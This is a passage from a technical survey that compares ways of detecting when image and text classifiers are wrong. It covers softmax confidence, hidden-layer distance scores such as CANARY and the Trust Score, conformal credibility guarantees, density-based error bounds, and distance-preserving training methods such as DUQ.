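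Part of the benefit may also come from identifying difficult classes rather than unusual images. Shin and Kim found that classes whose training images have widely scattered residuals also have higher error rates, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64. CANARY computes its percentiles over all classes together, so an image from a widely scattered class tends to receive a low typicality even if it is normal for that class. This can still improve the ranking, because answers naming that class are riskier on average, but it is weaker evidence about the particular image. Computing the percentiles within each class would show how much of the gain remains once class difficulty is accounted for.

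### Results on shifted photographs

The main test covers 19 rival scores and five networks trained on ImageNet. Each network is tested under 77 conditions. Seventy-five come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and the other two are ImageNet-A (difficult unaltered photographs) and ImageNet-R (paintings, drawings and other renditions of familiar classes). The table gives the mean AUROC over the 77 conditions for three of the networks. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, and Deep kNN is Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance, not Papernot and McDaniel's DkNN.

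| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Deep kNN | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

All three older distance scores did worse than MSP on every network in the table. The Trust Score, which uses the predicted class, came closest to MSP. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, it usually scored the wrong one as more reliable.

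That last figure is a poor guide to the Mahalanobis distance in general. The same score on the same network reached 0.8000 on ObjectNet, a separate photograph collection that Shin and Kim kept for a final test. It stayed above 0.5 in Jaeger's tests, which also used a ViT-B/16 but with different training. The jump from 0.42 to 0.80 between image collections suggests that the score is very sensitive to the kind of image or to details of the computation. Either would be a good reason to test the score before relying on it.

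CANARY improved on MSP by 0.0008 on ViT-B/16. In other words, among 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it put about eight more in the correct order. On EfficientNet-B4 the improvement was 0.0088, or 88 pairs. The gains follow a pattern across the five networks:

| Network | AUROC of MSP on unaltered images | Weight of MSP | Mean gain, 77 conditions | Gain on ImageNet-A | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ObjectNet |
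|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.0008 | 0.0023 | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 0.0062 | 0.0018 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.0045 | 0.0135 | 0.0146 | 0.0077 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.0079 | 0.0113 | 0.0191 | 0.0146 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0280 | 0.0174 |

The worse MSP ranks the answers on ordinary validation images, the more the hidden layer adds. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law. An engineer can therefore measure MSP on labelled validation images to estimate whether a distance score is worth adding. Shin and Kim also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. The version with the weaker MSP, at 0.8651, gained 0.0042, while the other gained 0.0008. They conclude that the quality of MSP caused the difference, but this is too strong a conclusion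 from one pair of networks, since the different fine-tuning could also have changed the hidden layer.

The gains are larger on photographs and drawings than on artificially corrupted images, but the averages barely reflect this because corruption accounts for 75 of the 77 conditions. Some distance scores beat MSP on photographs and drawings on their own. With ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-A, the Trust Score had an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.698 for MSP and 0.712 for CANARY. But with ResNet-50 on the same images, the Trust Score had an AUROC of 0.420, compared with 0.554 for MSP. A user would need labelled images from the new source to know which of these cases applied, and would then have less need for a general-purpose score.

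CANARY's main advantage is therefore its consistency. It equalled or beat MSP in 379 of the 385 combinations of network and condition by AUROC, and in 382 by e-AURC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. This consistency is less impressive for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, where CANARY gives MSP a weight of 0.95 and so can't differ much from it. The 385 results are also far from independent, since most come from the same photographs with different corruptions.

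The Trust Score equalled or beat MSP in only 17 of the 385 cases by AUROC, but in 130 by e-AURC, which gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. On Swin-B, it had a lower (better) e-AURC than MSP for every group of corruptions, so a user who plans to accept only the most trusted answers could reasonably prefer it for that model.

### How far to trust the gains

Shin and Kim tested their own method, CANARY, and some of their gains are very small. The average gain on ViT-B/16 is smaller than the 0.1 percentage point advantage they dismissed as noise when they compared ways of removing the main directions. The gain appears in 74 of that network's 77 conditions, so it is probably not pure chance, but few users would notice it.

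Their own results also include cases where other methods did better than CANARY. On ResNet-50, a method that combines softmax confidence with the length of a residual over the whole training set had a mean AUROC of 0.8407, compared with 0.8401 for CANARY. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a score based on the distance to the boundaries between classes reached 0.8007, compared with 0.7959 for CANARY and 0.7915 for MSP. On DINOv2, a transformer that learned its hidden representations without class labels, a combination of MSP and kernel PCA scored slightly higher than CANARY. This was one of the two cases where kernel PCA helped.

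CANARY also misses some errors, as Shin and Kim acknowledge. If an image looks typical of the wrong class in the hidden layer, its distance to that class is small and CANARY does not lower its score. Li and colleagues' dogs among the cats are errors of this kind. CANARY can still help somewhat on ImageNet-A, because many of the misclassified photographs are unusual for the class the network chose. But even with CANARY, the AUROC on ImageNet-A was only 0.687 for ViT-B/16 and 0.556 for ResNet-50, so both networks still made many errors that neither MSP nor the distance could identify.

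The method needs little extra memory or computation. For ViT-B/16, the reference set takes about 0.6 gigabytes, and the extra computation takes about 50 microseconds for a single image on a consumer graphics card. Even a modest gain is therefore worthwhile for a network like EfficientNet-B4, provided the engineer can keep the training data's hidden representations.

### A simple distance that made the ranking worse

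Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, asked the same question on a smaller scale, without a new method to promote. The experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 that classified 92.92 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly and misclassified 708. The distance was deliberately simple. Gogulapati rescaled each of the 512 activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a set of correctly classified images, then measured how far the new vector $u(x)$ was from the mean $c_{\hat y}$ of its predicted class:

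$$d(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{512}\,\lVert u(x)-c_{\hat y}\rVert^2}$$

Gogulapati computed the class means from 931 correctly classified images that the network had not trained on. The other two signals were MSP and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. To combine the signals, Gogulapati used logistic regression, which multiplies each signal by a fitted weight and turns the sum into a probability of error. The weights were fitted on a separate set of 1,000 images, 76 of which the network misclassified.

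| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers | Answers accepted under a certified 5% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 62.0% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 80.6% |

Misclassified images were farther from their predicted class on average (0.714) than correctly classified ones (0.558), so the distance carried information about correctness. But adding it to MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC by 0.042. Gogulapati recomputed this difference on 2,000 random resamples of the test images, and 95 percent of the results were between 0.035 and 0.049. Adding the distance hurt performance most among the answers that a user would accept first. At 90 percent coverage, however, the accepted answers included 286 errors with the combination of all three and 281 with entropy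 alone.

The last column of the table comes from a test closer to practical use, where a user may want statistical evidence that a threshold will keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5 percent on new images from the same source. Gogulapati counted the errors among accepted images in a separate calibration set and computed an upper limit for the true error rate. Because the study compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, each limit had to be set very conservatively to keep the overall confidence at 95 percent. For entropy, 15 errors among 846 accepted calibration images gave an upper limit of 4.03 percent, and the error rate on the accepted test images was 2.05 percent.

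With few labelled images, a poor ranking can leave no threshold that meets the requirement. Under these rules, even a threshold that lets through no errors must accept at least 171 calibration images before the upper limit drops below 5 percent, which is more than two thirds of the images when there are only 250. MSP and entropy met the requirement and accepted about 71 percent of the test images. Neither the distance nor the combination of all three had a qualifying threshold, so with either, a user would have had to reject every answer.

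The two methods combine their signals differently, which can explain why this result seems to contradict CANARY. Logistic regression gave the distance a nonzero weight, even though a weight of zero would have kept the higher AUROC, because it is fitted to estimate the probability of error accurately rather than to rank answers well. By one measure, the probabilities from all three signals were slightly better calibrated than those from MSP and entropy, even though they ranked the answers worse. In Jaeger's results, the Mahalanobis distance similarly ranked errors poorly but gave competitive calibration after rescaling. CANARY chooses its weight by AUROC, so a distance that worsens the ranking on validation images gets little or no weight.

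Gogulapati suggests a plausible but untested explanation for why the damage was concentrated among confident answers. Most MSP values were close to 1 (the mean was 0.981), and the tiny differences between them may still help rank these answers. A distance term of ordinary size can overwhelm those differences. CANARY's conversion to percentiles would avoid at least part of this problem, because it spreads the crowded MSP values evenly from 0 to 1.

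Gogulapati also raises redundancy as a possible explanation. The rank correlation between distance and MSP or entropy was about 0.39, so the signals overlapped only partly. What distance added beyond MSP may have been mostly noise. The correlation alone can't show whether distance adds useful information, because a signal can differ from MSP and still be unrelated to errors.

Gogulapati notes that the study covers one training run of one network on one data set, without corrupted or unfamiliar images, and that its distance ignores clusters within a class and correlations between activations. A nearest-neighbour distance or the Trust Score might have done better. The study gives reason to check whether adding a distance score helps, but it does not show that every distance is useless.

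### Text classifiers and related methods

For text, the evidence is stronger for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for predicting errors. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) examined classifiers that match a user's written request to one of a list of intents. A request outside the list can't be classified correctly, so detecting it prevents an error. The paper compared the Mahalanobis distance with MSP and a likelihood ratio, and reported that transformers combined with the Mahalanobis distance gave the best results to that date. Plain Euclidean distance did far worse, so accounting for the spread of the activations mattered. The Mahalanobis distance kept its advantage in a smaller network trained to imitate the original.

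These results do not cover requests that belong to one listed intent but receive the label of another. Such requests contain familiar words and may lie well inside the wrong cluster. On images, the Mahalanobis distance was good at detecting inputs from outside the known classes but poor at detecting errors among the known classes, and the text results do not rule out the same pattern.

Another approach changes the hidden layer during training and keeps MSP as the score. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for networks that compare an image with a written description of each class. Training adds artificial hidden representations of uncertain images and pushes them away from the classes, which makes the network less confident about inputs that fall between classes. The paper attributes its improvement to this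 training rather than to a new confidence score. If the method works as intended, a separate distance score can add less, which fits the headroom pattern.

Distances computed from the outputs are more limited. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) measures how far the list of class probabilities is from the average list for correct answers in the same class, and returns "unknown" if the distance is too large. For a confident network, that average is close to 1 for the class and 0 for the others. If the average were exactly 1 and 0, the distance in a ten-class problem would be between 1.05 and 1.41 times the gap between the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and 1. The method takes little compute and gives the user an explicit way to abstain, but its ranking can't differ much from MSP's.

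### Networks trained to estimate reliability

An engineer can train another network to estimate how reliable the classifier's answers are, instead of choosing a distance formula. ConfidNet's added component learns to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the *true* class. Suppose the classifier gives an airplane picture probabilities of 0.047 for airplane, 0.936 for cat and 0.017 for truck. MSP is 0.936, but the target for ConfidNet is 0.047. The true class of a new picture is unknown, so the added component estimates this probability from what it learned on labelled pictures.

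In the common protocol, ConfidNet's results varied widely between data sets. These are the AUROC values that Jaeger and colleagues measured on ordinary images with the convolutional networks:

| Collection | MSP | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON-17 | 0.892 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| BREEDS | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| SVHN | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| iWildCam | 0.891 | 0.708 |

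The gain on tissue images is larger than any average gain from CANARY, but the loss on wildlife photographs is larger still. Short training may have contributed to that loss, since Jaeger and colleagues trained the added component for 8 rounds on the wildlife photographs (iWildCam) and 220 on CIFAR. But it can't be the whole explanation, because 4 rounds were enough for the good result on the tissue images (CAMELYON-17). Two other methods that learn a confidence score during training also failed to generalise to the more complex data sets.

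Bi (2026), in *Decomposing A Neural Learner*, trains a reliability network together with the classifier from the start. The underlying idea is that the input determines the label in some regions of the data but is irrelevant in others. The probability of label $y$ is therefore a mixture:

$$p(y\mid x) = w(x)\,p_1(y\mid x) + \big(1-w(x)\big)\,p_{\text{rand}}(y)$$

The classifier learns $p_1$, the predictable part. The distribution $p_{\text{rand}}$ is the same for every input, and the reliability $w(x)$ is the probability that the label is predictable.

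The training data doesn't show which examples are predictable, so the method alternates between two steps. It first estimates, for each example, the probability that the label came from the predictable part. For example, if $w(x)$ is 0.8 and the observed label has probability 0.1 under the classifier and 0.5 under random labelling, the estimate is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or about 0.44. The method then updates both networks, giving this example a weight of 0.44 in training the classifier. Over many repetitions, the classifier concentrates on the regions where labels follow a pattern, and the reliability network learns where those regions are.

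On simulated data with two input features, the method recovered the true pattern of reliability well, and accuracy rose as Bi restricted the test to examples with higher reliability. The second test used 15-minute share prices of the bank JPMorgan Chase to predict whether the next average price would fall below, within or above the quoted range. Overall accuracy was 44 percent, the same as for an ordinary classifier. The predictable part alone exceeded 44 percent accuracy only for examples with an estimated reliability of at least 0.9.

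Bi does not compare the reliability score with MSP or with a distance score, so the experiments don't show whether the second network was necessary. Both networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 64 units. The method needs continuous inputs and a reliability that changes smoothly, and training is not guaranteed to find the right decomposition. Unlike a plain distance score, the reliability score is correctly low in a region full of contradictory labels, even if the region contains thousands of training examples. But for an input far from all the training examples, the reliability network has to extrapolate, just as the classifier does.

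## What can be proved about distance and reliability

Experiments can only compare scores on particular networks and images, while a theorem covers every network that meets its conditions. But no theorem can prove that an answer is right from the input's resemblance to the training data alone, as a small example shows.

Suppose that in one dense region of a hidden layer, 60 percent of inputs belong to class A and 40 percent to class B, and nothing in their hidden representations distinguishes the two classes. A classifier can do no better there than always answer A, and it will then be wrong 40 percent of the time, however many training examples surround the input.

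An input doesn't have to be close to the training data to be classified correctly. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each input has two features, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label is the sign of the first feature, apart from occasional labelling noise, and the second feature has no effect on it. The input (1, 1000) is a thousand standard deviations away from typical data, but if the same rule holds there, a classifier that uses only the first feature is as accurate on it as on any other input. Whether such an input should raise an alarm depends on the second feature. It probably should if that feature is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

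Together, these two cases can make a distance score worse than guessing. Suppose a classifier receives 50 inputs from the noisy dense region, where it makes 20 errors, and 50 from a sparse region, where it makes none. A score that rates all the dense inputs as equally reliable, and more reliable than any sparse one, has an AUROC of 0.19, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A proof about distance therefore needs an assumption about how labels vary with position, or it can only guarantee something weaker than a correct answer.

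### What credibility guarantees

Conformal prediction, the framework behind DkNN's credibility score, gives the weaker guarantee, which limits how often an ordinary input can look strange. Gammerman and Vovk (2008) prove this in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* for any *nonconformity measure*, a rule that scores how badly each labelled example fits. DkNN's count of disagreeing neighbours is one such rule. The proof requires the examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition.

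A label's *p-value* is, as in DkNN, the share of held-out examples that fit at least as badly as the new input does with that label, except that Gammerman and Vovk also count the new input itself. With 99 held-out examples, there are 100 scores for how badly an example fits. The true label's p-value is 0.05 or less only if at most five of these scores, including the new input's own, are at least as high as the new input's. At most five of the 100 examples can meet this condition, and the new input is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the probability is at most 5 percent. The same reasoning gives a probability of at most $\epsilon$ for any threshold $\epsilon$. Credibility is the highest p-value among all labels, so it can't be lower than the true label's, and it obeys the same limit.

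Papernot and McDaniel leave the new input out of the count, which weakens the limit slightly. With their 750 calibration examples, the chance of a credibility of 5 percent or less can reach 5.06 percent. With ten examples, the chance of a credibility of 10 percent or less can reach 18 percent.

The guarantee limits false alarms, but not how many answers with high credibility are wrong. It would still hold if the nonconformity measure were a random number, so it is no evidence that hidden layers are useful. A good measure gives low p-values to wrong labels more often than a poor one does, and only experiments can show whether a particular measure is good.

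The theorem also limits confident errors, but as a share of all inputs, not of confident answers. An answer counts as confident here if every other label has a p-value of at most 1 percent. When such an answer is wrong, the true label has a p-value of at most 1 percent, which can happen for at most 1 percent of all inputs. If only 200 of 10,000 answers are confident, 100 of those 200 could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Papernot and McDaniel define confidence as 1 minus the second-highest p-value and describe it as the likelihood that the prediction is correct, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

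Gammerman and Vovk suggest trusting an answer only if its confidence is close to 100 percent and its credibility is at least about 5 percent. In one of their examples, a support vector machine classified a handwritten 6 as a 4. Confidence was 98.93 percent because no other label had a p-value above 1.07 percent. But credibility, which is the p-value of the chosen label, was only 1.43 percent, so no label fitted well.

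The probability in the theorem is an average over inputs. If one picture in ten is blurred, the 5 percent limit allows half of the blurred pictures to have a low p-value for their true label, as long as none of the sharp ones do. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, measured this problem on data for which the probability of each label is known or can be estimated from the votes of several annotators. They tested four conformal methods, which produce sets of labels that should contain the true one 90 percent of the time. On the MiceBone data set, all four methods achieved this on average, but only 74 to 79 percent of individual inputs reached 90 percent. On synthetic data, 61 to 64 percent did. The methods used class probabilities rather than hidden layers, but the theorem has the same limit for both. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*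 (2025) proposes using the Trust Score to reduce such differences between inputs.

When the data source changes, the new example's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the scores, and the proof fails. Papernot and McDaniel measured low average credibility for letters given to a digit classifier, but no theorem guarantees that result. A letter O whose neighbours are all zeros would get high credibility, and so would a picture of a dog whose neighbours are all pictures of cats.

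In their demonstration, Gammerman and Vovk made the data exchangeable by shuffling 9,298 handwritten digits, and they revealed the true label after each prediction. At a confidence level of 97.5 percent, the set of predicted labels missed the true one about 250 times, close to the expected 2.5 percent. Users can't shuffle images that arrive over months from an ageing camera, so those images may not be exchangeable.

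### The Trust Score theorem

Jiang and colleagues obtain a stronger result for the Trust Score by assuming that position predicts the label. They compare the classifier's answer with that of the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which always chooses the most probable label for an input:

$$h^*(x) = \arg\max_c P(c \mid x)$$

No classifier can have a lower error rate than this one, but it is still wrong 40 percent of the time in the noisy region described above.

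The theorem assumes that the examples of each class lie mostly on a smooth surface of limited curvature, with a share $\eta$ of stray examples elsewhere. The density on the surface must stay above some minimum and change regularly at the edge of the class's dense part, $M_c$. The engineer must discard a larger share of each class than $\eta$, so that the stray examples can be removed. Finally, relative distance has to predict which class is more likely. For some margin $\gamma$ and every input $x$,

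$$\frac{d(x,M_i)}{d(x,M_j)} < 1-\gamma \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(i\mid x) > P(j\mid x)$$

If these conditions hold and there are enough training examples, then with high probability every classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal one on every input whose Trust Score is sufficiently far above $1/(1-\gamma)$, and disagrees with it on every input whose Trust Score is sufficiently far below $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and unlimited data, the thresholds are 1.25 and 0.8, and the theorem does not cover scores between them.

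The last assumption already contains most of the result, because it links closeness to the more probable class. The proof adds that a finite sample is enough to estimate the distances. The assumption also covers inputs far from all training data, where nobody can check it. The theorem can therefore imply that the classification is reliable even for a remote input such as (10,10) in the earlier example, which had a Trust Score of 1.72.

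Classifications with high Trust Scores can still have a high error rate, and the cleaning step can remove the training examples that would reveal it. Suppose class B has 10,000 training examples in its own dense cluster and 400 spread thinly among the 600 examples of class A. Discarding the 5 percent of B with the lowest density removes all 400. Only examples of A remain in that region, so the answer A gets a high Trust Score there. That answer agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier but is wrong 40 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem identifies unreasonable decisions and does not guarantee that the score predicts misclassification.

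A learned hidden layer may violate several of the assumptions. Training adjusted the weights to move the stored images' vectors towards their classes, so these vectors are not a fresh sample, and new images of the same class may lie farther out. An engineer could fix this by using held-out images as the reference set, but would then have fewer images for training. The relation between distance and label can also fail, for instance if a few unusual trucks have hidden representations closer to the airplanes than to other trucks.

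Even if every assumption holds, the theorem compares the network with the best classifier that sees only the hidden representation. A better classifier that sees the original picture might give a different answer.

The theorem also requires the cleaning step, which Jiang and colleagues skipped for images. They report that choosing a discarded share by cross-validation did not improve the results, so skipping the step probably doesn't explain the score's weak performance on images. The number of training examples is a bigger obstacle. The proof's upper bound on the error in locating the dense parts shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/(2d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the dimension of the data. Jiang and colleagues used PCA to reduce the data to 20 dimensions. If the data fill all 20, halving the bound would take about a trillion times as many examples. The actual error may be much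 smaller than the bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this on CIFAR-10.

### Counting training images near a linear region

Vaughn and colleagues sorted patients by which of a network's five hidden units were active. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to deep networks and derived an error bound for each group. The networks consist of linear steps and *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. All inputs that produce the same on-off pattern of units therefore go through the same linear function, a weighted sum plus a constant. Each pattern corresponds to one region of the input space.

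Suppose region $i$ contains $N_i$ training images and the network misclassifies a share $\hat R_i$ of them. For a network fixed in advance, a standard inequality limits the region's true error rate $R_i$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_i \le \hat R_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N_i}}$$

With no training errors and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.14 for a region containing 100 training images and 0.43 for a region containing ten. The limit is infinite for an empty region, and in a deep network the vast majority of test images fall in empty regions.

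Ji and colleagues therefore add a smoothing step, which lets each region use the training images in similar regions. If the patterns of regions $i$ and $j$ differ in $H_{ij}$ units, an image in region $j$ counts for region $i$ with weight

$$k_{ij} = e^{-H_{ij}^2/2\rho^2}$$

With $\rho = 16$, a common choice in their ResNet-50 experiments, an image whose pattern differs in 16 units has a weight of 0.61, and one that differs in 64 units has a weight of 0.0003. Adding up the weights of all training images gives the density around the region. Ji and colleagues divide it by the total over all patterns, so that the densities $P_i$ add up to 1. With $N$ training images in total, the new bound is

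$$R^*_i \le \hat R^*_i + \frac{1}{P_i}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat R^*_i$ is a weighted measure of the training errors in and around the region, and $R^*_i$ is its expected value. The bound is low where many training images are nearby and the network classifies them correctly.

This bound applies to the smoothed error, not to the error for one input or even one region. A small region where the network is always wrong can have a low smoothed error if the network is right in the surrounding regions. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which more data would not remove.

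The bound is also far too loose to use as an error rate, so it can only serve to rank the answers. In a layer of 512 units, 130,816 patterns differ from any given pattern in exactly two units, so with the values of $\rho$ in the experiments, no region can have a density above about 1/130,000. For 42,500 training images and $\delta = 0.001$, the second term of the bound exceeds 1,000, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

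The proof assumes a fixed network and newly drawn images, but the experiments use the network's training images. If the network has learned nearly all of them, including mislabelled ones, $\hat R^*_i$ is close to zero everywhere and the ranking depends almost entirely on density. A dense region with contradictory labels would then appear reliable.

In the experiments, Ji and colleagues used only the on-off pattern of the last ReLU layer. They trained ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five training runs each. They chose $\rho$ and $\delta$ by how well the bound found errors on 7,500 validation images. The AUROC for finding misclassified test images was as follows, with a version of Lee and colleagues' distance method as the class distance:

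| Data and network | Ji's bound | Entropy | MSP | Class distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.898 | 0.669 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.471 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.739 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.827 | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.476 |

The bound did better than MSP on both VGG16 networks and worse on both ResNet-50 networks. It beat entropy on only one of the four networks. Ji and colleagues report that its AUROC was on average 0.006 below that of the best method, but this figure matches only the two CIFAR-10 networks. Over all four networks, the average shortfall is 0.011, compared with 0.003 for entropy.

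They also report that rejecting answers with high bounds raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from between 70 and 73 percent to about 90 percent, averaged over all thresholds. Rejecting answers with high entropy worked about as well. The bound was more useful for detecting unfamiliar images. When these were house numbers, its AUROC was 0.886 and 0.915 on the two CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.850 and 0.858 for MSP.

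### When different inputs share a hidden representation

Training can also remove the distances that a score depends on. In *feature collapse*, a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same hidden representation. Ordinary training can cause this in the two-feature example, because the second feature doesn't help predict the label and the network can ignore it. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) then have the same hidden representation, so (1, 1000) is no longer remote by any measure computed from that layer.

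One remedy is to train the network so that distances between hidden representations stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

A network that meets this condition for positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ is *bi-Lipschitz*. The lower limit prevents different inputs from having the same hidden representation, and the upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in that representation.

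Van Amersfoort and colleagues developed a method called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) for this purpose. It replaces softmax with an RBF layer, the kind of unit that Duch used in his small networks. Each class $c$ has a centre $e_c$ with $n$ entries and its own weight table $W_c$, and the match between an input and the class is

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c\,\phi(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

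DUQ chooses the class with the best match and uses the distance to its centre as the uncertainty. To counter feature collapse, training adds a *gradient penalty*:

$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\rVert^2-1\Big)^2$$

The gradient measures how quickly the total match changes with the input, and the penalty is high if that change is too slow or too fast. On a toy problem with two features, a version that penalised only fast changes remained certain in places far from the training data.

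It is unclear why the penalty works. It controls the rate of change along only one direction at each input, so a CIFAR picture can still change in 3,071 other directions with, to a first approximation, no effect on the total match. Shin and Kim make a similar point about the directions that MSP ignores. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation speculative and concede that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

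The DUQ experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. An ordinary softmax network reached 0.906 and an ensemble of five networks 0.933, so DUQ beat the single ordinary network only with the penalty. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2 to 93.2 percent. On clothing images, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar ones, a weak penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955 and a strong one lowered it to 0.934. The penalty's weight for CIFAR-10 was chosen by how well DUQ detected its own errors on validation images, whereas the main comparisons measure how well it detects unfamiliar images.

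### Distance preservation in larger networks

DUQ has been hard to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did not produce a model of reasonable quality, and gives the gradient penalty as the suspected cause. Training succeeded with *spectral normalisation* in place of the penalty. This technique limits how much each layer can stretch a vector. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) also uses it, with an output layer that becomes less certain away from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), or DDU, measures the density of the training data around a hidden representation, and encourages a bi-Lipschitz hidden layer so that this density is meaningful.

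The technique relies on the structure of a ResNet, whose blocks add a correction $g(x)$ to their input. If $g$ never changes by more than $c$ times the change in its input, with $c<1$, the distance between two outputs of a block is at least $1-c$ times the distance between the inputs. With $c=0.5$, the guaranteed minimum is half the original distance after one block, but less than a thousandth after ten. The guarantee is therefore weak for a deep network, even if the actual distances are much larger.

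Most image classifiers have no guarantee of preserving distances between inputs. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that a network can't be bi-Lipschitz if its output has fewer dimensions than its input, as in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR, which reduces 3,072 numbers to 512. The paper adds that looser limits usually work better in practice and still improve the uncertainty estimates, so the benefit probably doesn't come from strict distance preservation.

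Implementations also depart from the theory. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that SNGP normalises the convolutions but not the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. In trained ResNets, those layers could stretch differences by a factor of up to about 12.

A more basic objection is that the network may preserve the wrong distance. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that choosing a suitable distance for high-dimensional data is difficult, and that spectral normalisation uses the Euclidean distance between inputs. For photographs, this is the distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of similarity, so preserving it strictly would remove part of what makes hidden layers useful.

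*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that a small upper limit can itself cause feature collapse, because the outputs then concentrate around their mean. This argument is less convincing, because halving every hidden representation also halves the spread but leaves the order of all distances unchanged, so a distance score still ranks the inputs the same way.

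Despite these objections, the methods often detect unfamiliar images well. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports a CIFAR-100 comparison in which DDU separated house numbers from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.829 for an ensemble. DUQ with spectral normalisation reached 0.887, but its results varied much more between runs.

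Evidence that such methods find ordinary errors is weaker. In the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, an unmodified ResNet-50 was highly competitive at deciding which ImageNet answers to reject. They attribute the success of the methods that beat it mainly to how those methods build their ensembles. PostNet, which derives its uncertainty from the density of the training data, consistently did worse than the unmodified network. DUQ did better at choosing which CIFAR-10 images people should label next, where its single network came close to the ensembles. This result supports using DUQ to collect training data, but not to judge a finished classifier's answers.

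### Neural collapse

Feature collapse differs from *neural collapse*, in which the training examples of each class converge towards a single point in the penultimate layer. Neural collapse tends to happen when training continues after the network already classifies its training data correctly, and the network may still map an image unlike the training data somewhere else. Feature collapse can affect otherwise unrelated inputs if the network ignores the differences between them, and it can occur while the training examples of each class are still spread out.

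DUQ shows that tight classes need not prevent the detection of unfamiliar images. Its training pulls the images of each class towards their centre, but the penalty helps keep the network sensitive to changes in the input. Most CIFAR-10 test images matched their class almost perfectly, while the matches for unfamiliar images of house numbers were spread over the whole range. Sun and colleagues' contrastive training also pulled each class together and improved detection. The two kinds of collapse may still be linked. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the varied images within a CIFAR-10 class lead the network to move more diverse inputs to the class centre, which would explain why the penalty helped so much on CIFAR-10.

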